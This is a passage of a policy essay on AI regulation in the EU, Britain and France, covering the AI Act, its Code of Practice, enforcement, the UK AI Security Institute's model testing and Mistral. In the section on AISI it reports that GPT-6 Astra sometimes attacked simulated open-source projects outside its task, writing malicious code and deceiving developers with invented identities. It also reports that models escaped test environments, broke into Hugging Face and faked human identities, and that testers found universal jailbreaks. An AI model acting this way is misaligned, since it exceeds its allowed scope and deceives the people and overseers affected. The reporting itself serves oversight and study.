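Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens requires about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold. Doubling the parameters raises the total to about 1.8 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

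Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. As Schwab and colleagues note, a provider can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. It may need to do so often. The law firm Slaughter and May points out in *The EU AI Act*, a September 2026 briefing, that a small "student" model can acquire many abilities of a large "teacher" model through distillation, or training on the larger model's outputs. Under the Commission's guidelines, the teacher's training does not count towards the student's total. Meanwhile, as AI advances, more and more models will cross the threshold, perhaps more than the Commission can supervise.

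#### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or what a risk assessment should contain. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that fills in these details. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the chairs who drafted it, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

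A developer that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a framework explaining how it will judge and limit risks. It must also evaluate each model before release, send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, and report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on their severity. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes these as parts of one process, in which tests produce claims about what a model can and cannot safely do, documents let outsiders check those claims, and incidents reveal where they were wrong.

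Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties in the Act either way. A company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. But Slaughter and May warn that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signatories mostly gain goodwill.

### Can developers keep a separate European version?

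Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, doubts that the AI Act will spread as the GDPR did. In *The Window Is Closing for the EU AI Act to Have a Brussels Effect* (2026), which Schwab and colleagues summarise, he argues that developers can comply with the Act in Europe without doing so elsewhere. Training the model is the expensive part, and a developer can sell the same model everywhere. Only the risk assessments and disclosures need to differ, so the developer can give European customers the full set and everyone else the minimum at little extra cost.

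Christoph allows one exception. If the rules for the most capable models eventually require changes to the model itself, European requirements could shape what developers do everywhere, as long as the EU specifies them early enough.

A Kenyan research programme had already published the opposite view in Iradukunda's *Leveraging the EU AI Code of Practice for Global South AI Safety* (2025), which Schwab and colleagues also discuss. The paper holds that the Code's safety measures act on the model throughout, not on the products built from it. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so the Code becomes the global baseline for companies that sign.

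Both expect a rule to spread if it changes the model, so they disagree less than they seem to. They differ over how much of the Code does that, and the answer varies by measure. A developer cannot limit protection against theft to the EU, because a model stolen from a server in Virginia is the same as one stolen in Dublin. Testing is nearly as hard to limit. Once a developer has found through testing for the AI Office that its model can help with a cyberattack, it knows this about the model it sells in Brazil too.

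Developers can, however, easily confine their reports to Europe, along with some of the most important safeguards. Many developers rely partly on separate filters that check a user's request or the model's answer, and a company could run stricter filters for European users without retraining the model. A developer may therefore have to identify a danger that its model poses everywhere but could still reduce it only in Europe. Iradukunda's argument thus covers less of the Code than it first appears to.

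#### What developers have done

Signatures are the easiest evidence to find. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the Code. Meta is the most prominent developer that refused. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules.

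xAI's choice is awkward for anyone who thinks that safety rules are the heaviest burden in the Code. The likeliest explanation is that the safety chapter asked for little that the leading developers were not already doing. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the measures in the third draft with the companies' own published policies. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies.

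The Brussels effect is hard to measure. If a company tests its models for dangerous abilities worldwide and signs a European code that requires such tests, the code may have changed nothing. The code could still be useful, because a company that later wanted to drop a test would risk a fine. California's 2025 law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so EU rules may not be the cause of a worldwide improvement.

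The best example of a worldwide change comes from another part of the Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Plain text is difficult to mark, but one method slightly biases the model's choice of words, leaving a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but software can detect. According to Slaughter and May, Anthropic introduced a text watermark that affects word choice, applied it to users everywhere and explicitly linked it to the Act. Many users were angry that a European rule could alter their text, even slightly.

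Slaughter and May suggest that Anthropic may simply have wanted to save computing power, because running different models in different regions takes a great deal of it. The watermark would still be evidence for the Brussels effect in that case, because the difficulty of running separate versions is what Bradford meant by non-divisibility. But this evidence comes from one company, and others have been slower. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that OpenAI had extended its own marks from images to audio by August 2026 and was leaving text for later.

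Developers have also kept products out of Europe or released them late. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish data protection authority raised questions. In 2024 Apple held back its AI features there, citing the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, barred companies and individuals based in the EU from using them directly.

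The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply in any of these cases, so none of them shows that those duties drive developers away. They do show that a company that cannot cheaply make a European version of a model can still release the ordinary version in Europe later, an option the worked example leaves out. Slaughter and May expect the Act to delay or prevent some releases, partly because developers face an open-ended risk. The Act covers systems whose output people use in the EU, and a company may struggle to stop someone from sharing a text or picture there.

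Delays of a few months do the public little harm, but they harm European start-ups more if American rivals can build on a new model first. Such delays are the clearest way European precaution might slow the region's attempt to catch up. The examples so far mostly concern privacy and competition law, so it is too early to say how much the AI Act adds to them.

#### Spreading the paperwork

Even divisible rules can spread if other governments find the results useful. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph advises the EU to make its paperwork the easiest to reuse. If every report on a model stated which version the testers had examined, what access they had, which methods they used and which dangers they looked for, a regulator in Tokyo could decide whether to accept the tests without repeating them. A developer would then prepare one report for five countries instead of a separate one for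 each.

This influence is more modest than the GDPR's, but it suits middle powers well because it would give governments without large testing teams information they could not get for themselves. Its value depends on the quality of European reports, since regulators gain little from a document that a developer wrote mainly to satisfy its lawyers.

Few governments have copied the Act itself. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had two AI laws resembling it and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Slaughter and May also see features of the Act in South Korea's law, including transparency duties and separate treatment of riskier uses. In Schwab and colleagues' survey of 20 jurisdictions, ten had no binding rule on general-purpose AI in force, and the EU accounted for 26 of the 85 binding provisions. Most countries have not adopted the Act's vocabulary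 either. Only eight of the survey's 52 definitions were for "general-purpose AI", while 27 were for "generative AI", a narrower term that describes what a model produces.

Siegmann and Anderljung had expected more in 2022, when they tentatively concluded that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the Act. They thought companies were especially likely to comply worldwide with its rules for high-risk systems. The EU has since postponed those rules.

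### What applies now, and what the EU postponed

The Act takes effect in stages. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, new general-purpose models have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for another year. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, changed several later dates. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* notes that the package took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied.

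| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; duties to disclose and mark AI content |
| December 2026 | A new ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material; the marking duty for systems released before August 2026 |
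| August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems, postponed from August 2026 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

The official reason for the delay was that companies could not yet know how to comply. The Act states its high-risk duties in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. Kaminski compares this arrangement to an exoskeleton, with hard law on the outside and softer standards within. The standards were late, and the law firm King & Spalding, in *Reading Between the Lines*, calls it a structural deficiency that a regulator had to ask for an extension before its own rules took effect. In September 2026, Slaughter and May reported that the standards had still not appeared. The new dates are fixed, so companies could face the same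 problem in 2027.

This is much the danger Rignell described in 2023, that a European law would arrive before the tools for complying with it. The EU gave up some precaution to relieve its companies, and the people who lose protection are those whom employers, banks and insurers use AI to judge. Earlier work on standards might have avoided much of that loss, so the EU itself partly caused the conflict between precaution and relief for companies.

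Politics also played a part. A report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had blamed regulation for some of Europe's economic weakness, and the Commission made deregulation a priority. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had confirmed by June 2025 that the EU might weaken the Act's safeguards before they applied.

### Enforcement since August 2026

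The package left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and on 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

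No other middle power has anything comparable. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of the 20 jurisdictions they studied had created a body to evaluate AI, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings. Enforcement is also more centralised than under the GDPR. A small country such as Estonia does not need its own experts on frontier models, because the Commission deals with OpenAI on behalf of all 27 members. Member states still have to enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, and progress has been slow. According to Yicai, only eight had told the Commission their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

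The new powers took effect just after an incident they seemed well suited to address. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 providers, according to the Spanish blog post *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed especially at companies that had avoided voluntary talks or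 had not published summaries of their training data.

The Commission soon became blunter. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. It had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

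Questions and warnings are a reasonable start for a regulator four months into the job. When the Commission began to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened cases against X, TikTok and Meta fairly quickly but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph argues in the article on the AI Office's powers that platforms took the law more seriously anyway, because they saw that the Commission was willing to investigate.

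The AI Office has fewer people for a harder job, however. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The unit can read what developers send and examine a few models closely, but it will have to rely on the companies' own tests for most of them. The capacity to enforce may now be a bigger problem for the EU than divisibility, another of Bradford's five conditions. The Commission could fix this fairly cheaply if it could find and hire the experts.

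#### Pressure from Washington

The American government objects to European regulation of its technology companies in general, and has tied its objections to trade. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* describes how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes in the EU's digital rules. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed the Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation with the EU on AI. The United States has also barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. It did so in December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X €120 million under that law.

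World Commerce Review argues that the order of events and officials' statements suggest that unfinished standards were not the only reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Reuters had reported that the Commission proposed the delay after large technology companies objected. Some member states and parts of the Commission wanted it too.

American pressure probably contributed to the EU's decision to postpone the high-risk rules, but it does not seem to have been the main cause. Those rules would have burdened thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers. The duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on a few American developers, took effect on time. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have made more sense to delay those duties instead.

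So far the big developers have been willing to do most of what those duties require, so the EU has not had to sacrifice much to defend them. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht expects developers to ask the American government for help as soon as a requirement becomes a real burden. An order to withdraw a leading model would test that prediction. It would also hurt Europe, because European companies would lose a tool that their American competitors kept.

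CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) recommends that the EU build a common approach with Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and other middle powers, instead of trying to become a third digital empire. It also recommends combining more moderate control over AI with competition law that reduces the power of the largest companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the think tank's members that supported or contributed to the project, though Microsoft at least has little to gain from the advice on competition law. A larger group would be harder for Washington to punish. But most of these countries prefer voluntary rules, so the EU would probably have to accept weaker duties to win them over.

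## Britain: influence through testing models

Britain left the European Union in 2020 and can no longer use the size of the EU's market to make developers follow its rules. It has instead sought influence by becoming very good at testing the models that American companies build. Rignell recommended much the same approach to France in 2023, the year Britain began it.

### From taskforce to institute

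In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government gave £100 million to a taskforce on general-purpose models. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, had just published an essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". He recruited researchers from universities and AI companies into the civil service.

On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, but the declaration imposed no duties. A second text mattered more for Britain's plans. In it, several leading developers and a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed that governments should help to test new models before their release. Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute to carry out this testing.

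Other governments quickly copied the institute. The United States announced its own during the summit, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed within about a year. An international network of these institutes, with ten members including Kenya and the EU, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The members have tested the same models together, partly to learn how small differences in method change the results. Britain had no AI rule for other countries to copy, unlike in embryo research, where they had copied its 14-day limit but seldom the regulator behind it.

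In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI). It would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and leave bias and freedom of speech alone. People worried about unfair decisions by software lost a potential ally. The institute kept working on the possibility that humans might lose control of advanced AI, although its name no longer suggests this. The Americans dropped "safety" from their institute's name four months later, and in December 2025 the network also dropped the word and made Britain its coordinator.

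In 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office, by comparison, has 36 people. The institute is the best-funded public body doing this kind of testing, according to Bloomberg, cited in Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Anthropic now spends more than the institute's annual budget on computing and infrastructure in a single day. Britain has therefore acquired a leading position in testing for a tiny fraction of what a frontier model would cost. This supports the claim in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that a middle power can afford the expertise to examine models it cannot build.

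### How the institute gets access

AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. It issues no licences, and developers don't need its approval to release a model. It works through voluntary agreements with the companies. Usually a developer gives the institute's staff access to a nearly finished model days or weeks before release. The staff test it and report the results to the company, which decides how to respond. The institute later publishes some of the results.

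Tests for dangerous abilities often need a version of the model with its safeguards switched off, which the developer has to provide because it isn't for sale. A public model refuses many requests to break into a network, for instance, so testing it mostly shows how well the refusals work rather than what the model could do without them. Without a company's help, AISI can test only the public model, as any customer could, and only after release.

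Companies were slow to keep the promise they had made at Bletchley. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only large developer that had given the institute any access before release. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

### What the tests have found

To measure hacking ability, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. The model works alone as an agent, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to try next. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system. The hardest, "Zero Energy", imitates a company network with stronger security controls. Its designers did not plant a way in, so a model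 has to find weaknesses they did not know about, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table combines that report's results with earlier ones from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and run counts from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
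|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

In the earlier tests, each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and the models were still improving when they reached it. Some of those failures may therefore be due more to the limit than to the models' abilities.

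The Zero Energy results are unlikely to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below 78%. An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. An attack could also be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

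The models had advantages that a real attacker would lack. OpenAI had disabled their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A bank with staff on duty all night would be harder to attack than the test network, but a school or a small council might not be. Criminals may also soon have a comparable model without safeguards.

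The institute had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). Now that two models succeed every time, AISI can no longer use Zero Energy to tell which of them is more dangerous, so it will need a harder test. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, had advised on the design of the ranges. It told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Britain could base that warning on its own evidence, without waiting for an American company or agency to share theirs.

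Another experiment tested whether GPT-6 Astra keeps to its assigned task. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model sometimes attacked simulated open-source software projects outside that task. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive the projects' developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. This happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they forbade it.

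An explicit ban is thus an easy and very effective precaution for anyone who uses AI agents, but it may not be enough. At a rate of 0.4%, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would have about 40 cases daily, though ordinary work may give the model less reason to break the ban than the test did.

Testing carries its own risks. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026), one of the three major incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment by September 2026 began in an AISI evaluation, where agents created false human identities to deceive people.

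AISI also tests models' safeguards by looking for "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that get a model to answer a whole class of dangerous questions. In December 2025 it reported that it had found one for every system it had tested, though they were getting harder to find. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

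### Do developers act on the results?

Developers have repaired safeguards because of AISI's work. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a universal jailbreak found by government testers had led it to restructure its defences, because patching that jailbreak alone would not have stopped similar attacks. OpenAI reported the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to changes in its products. These accounts are believable because the companies described specific faults and repairs, though both have reason to flatter a government partner.

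No developer is publicly known to have cancelled or delayed a release because of what AISI found. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). AISI's tests may have contributed to the six-week delay, but Amodei's "we" refers to the company. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards, when the Zero Energy results came out.

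It makes sense that AISI has more influence over whether developers fix their safeguards than over whether they release their models. Developers want to know about weaknesses in their safeguards, and AISI finds them for free. Holding back a finished model can cost a company a great deal of revenue, so companies will rarely do it on a foreign research body's advice.

### The five weeks without Anthropic's new model

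In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations but not to AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing.

The reason became clearer two weeks later, when Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had checked them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first and could ask this "because they're American companies". Three months earlier, an American export order had interrupted foreigners' access to some of the same companies' models.

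Britain regained its access on 12 October, after the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for it. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI therefore depends on the American government as well as on the developers. Britain had done nothing to provoke the request, could not have prevented it with better diplomacy, and could do little more than ask for it to be reversed. The quick reversal suggests that the American government still saw some value in British testing, or at least did not want a quarrel about it.

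### Growth, Paris and the missing bill

While the institute was building its reputation, other parts of the government were trying to catch up in AI. In January 2025 the government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, fifty recommendations by the venture capitalist Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the Bletchley summit. The plan called for "AI growth zones", where data centres would get planning permission and electricity faster, and for a twentyfold increase in public computing power for research by 2030.

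A twentyfold increase would still leave Britain with far less public computing power than a leading AI company uses. Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public computer, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips broadly comparable to the H100. Twenty machines of that size would have some 109,000, or about 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That would help British universities a good deal, but it would not be enough to train a frontier model.

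For anything larger, Britain has turned to American companies. In September 2025 they promised to invest £31 billion, most of it from Microsoft, alongside a technology agreement between the two governments. The United States suspended work on the agreement that December in a dispute over issues including food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. The promised data centres would bring jobs and let British firms run models in Britain, but they would not give the country models of its own.

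The two policies also draw on the same few experts. In 2026 Clifford took a global role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In a letter to the government, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said this created "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how ministers would protect the agency's independence.

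In February 2025 Britain and the United States both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. These objections suggest that Britain refused out of caution, but the government also had a strong interest in good relations with the new Trump administration. The Guardian reported that same month that the government was holding back its own AI bill for that reason.

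Labour's 2024 election manifesto had promised the bill, which was to place binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Those companies had little reason to want a law because, unlike British embryologists in the 1980s, they faced no threat of a ban. In November 2024 Kyle said the bill would come the following year, turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations, and make the institute more independent of ministers. By June 2025 the plan had become a broader bill that would also cover copyright and would not appear before 2026. At the start of December 2026 there was still no bill or timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

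### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and soon made AI a central part of his foreign policy. In September, before his first speech to the United Nations, he told reporters that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, together with AISI's expertise, could make it an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In the speech, he promised to put AI at the heart of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies.

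On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this appeared to be speeding up development (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, and whether AI could come to build better AI with no human involvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors also warned that nobody had reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

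Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A recent attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and he thought AI tools had probably helped the attackers. In the transcript published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credits the institute as one source of his decision to speak out, and credits Sunak, a Conservative opponent, with founding it. This is better evidence of AISI's influence than anything that has happened at a developer, because the head of government listened to its experts, who were close enough to the models to see a change coming.

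Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", named after the city that will host its summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
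- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails are practical. The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice already require much of what they call for, and AISI knows how to carry out the checks. Burnham's suggestion to place independent experts inside the AI companies goes beyond current practice. The first guardrail is harder to meet, because AISI says nobody can yet promise that a much more capable system would do what people want. Developers could only meet it in full by not building such systems until someone can make that promise.

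The fourth guardrail may be the most awkward to negotiate. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot keep it away from criminals. Many of the best models of this kind are Chinese, and France's Mistral publishes them too, so at least two G20 members, China and France, will have a reason to object if the guardrail strictly limits such models. Without strict limits, though, it may have little effect.

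The G20 generally works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. The United States is also a doubtful partner. Hours before Burnham spoke at the United Nations, President Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said America would "encourage it, not rein it in", as Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*. The easiest compact for Britain to get would therefore be a short statement of principles like the Bletchley declaration. It would be more useful if it included common formats for tests and incident reports. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered other countries AISI's expertise.

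The autumn Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. This is far more than the taskforce received in 2023, but the government has to spread it over testing frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs.

### Agreement first or law first

Asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before a national law. His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles through the G20 and then applied them at home.

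Two parliamentary committees want to move faster. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with duties proportionate to each system's risk. In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The state has no statutory power to gain access to a model and no power to stop one. Developers do not have to report serious incidents or provide evidence of safety before a release, and nothing controls how they use powerful models internally.

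Like Rignell, the committee argues that people and companies will use AI widely only if they trust it. Recent incidents, in which AI agents broke out of tests and got into government systems, have damaged that trust. But adoption has grown quickly without a safety law, and the committee's case is stronger on access. The weeks without Mythos 5.1 showed how easily a voluntary arrangement can lapse. The committee planned to ask the companies at an October hearing whether they should decide for themselves which models need independent testing, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

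The government has given several answers. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In its formal reply to the human rights committee, it stressed the role of existing regulators, such as those for data protection and equality. These regulators can act when a bank or an employer misuses AI, but they do not cover the training of a model or its use inside the company that built it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would mainly make hospitals, energy companies and data centres improve their cyber defences. It would also let ministers add requirements later, but Burnham accepted that it did not deal with the wider problem.

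The comparison with 2008 doesn't help the government much either. Britain already had a financial regulator with legal powers when the G20 met, so it could put the new principles into effect fairly quickly, but it has no such regulator for frontier AI. If Britain starts work on a bill only after the summit in November 2027, the duties may not apply until 2029. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait for the summit.

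A British law would have limits, though. It could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there, so AISI would probably not have obtained that model even with a statutory right of access. A developer facing a conflict between British law and a request from the White House could also release its product later in Britain, as Google and others have done in the EU. Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a delay there would cost the developer less.

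Some duties would carry little of that risk. The leading developers already write safety reports and give notice of serious incidents under European rules, so a British law that accepted the same documents would add almost nothing to their work. It would give AISI a legal right to information that developers now provide voluntarily. A power to stop a model would be far more likely to anger the US government, and Britain could leave it for later. Britain's size did not prevent it from imposing the lighter duties first, and it seems to have postponed them along with this power mainly to protect its relations with the United States and with the companies whose investment and cooperation it wants.

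Byrne is meanwhile testing how much he can obtain without a law. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic removed confidential passages before METR published its report. Byrne asked for the full text. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the missing information could help other developers go faster. White conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

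## France: a national AI company and a series of summits

France did not take Rignell's 2023 advice at first and spent most of the next two years trying to catch up in AI. It resisted binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models and hosted a summit at which safety was one topic among several. In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together again, this time to talk about safety.

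### Betting on Mistral

Three French researchers who had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. They raised €105 million two months later, before they had a product. Mistral's first models were small, good for their size and free to download. In the company's own tests in February 2024, its best model came second only to OpenAI's GPT-4 among models that developers could pay to use online. Catching up must have looked more realistic then than it had the previous summer.

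Mistral's funding rounds have grown quickly, from €1.7 billion in September 2025, led by the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, to €3 billion a year later, led by Samsung (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). The second round's co-leaders included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up so that the continent's largest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the investors, alongside Nvidia and several American venture funds.

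Mistral says its 2026 funding round is the largest any European technology company has completed. The money would cover about one month of Anthropic's current spending on computing and infrastructure.

The difference is visible in the models' test scores. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single index. It published the leaders' scores on a new version of the index in late October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) gives the score for Mistral's best model.

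| Model | Developer's country | Score, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 25 |

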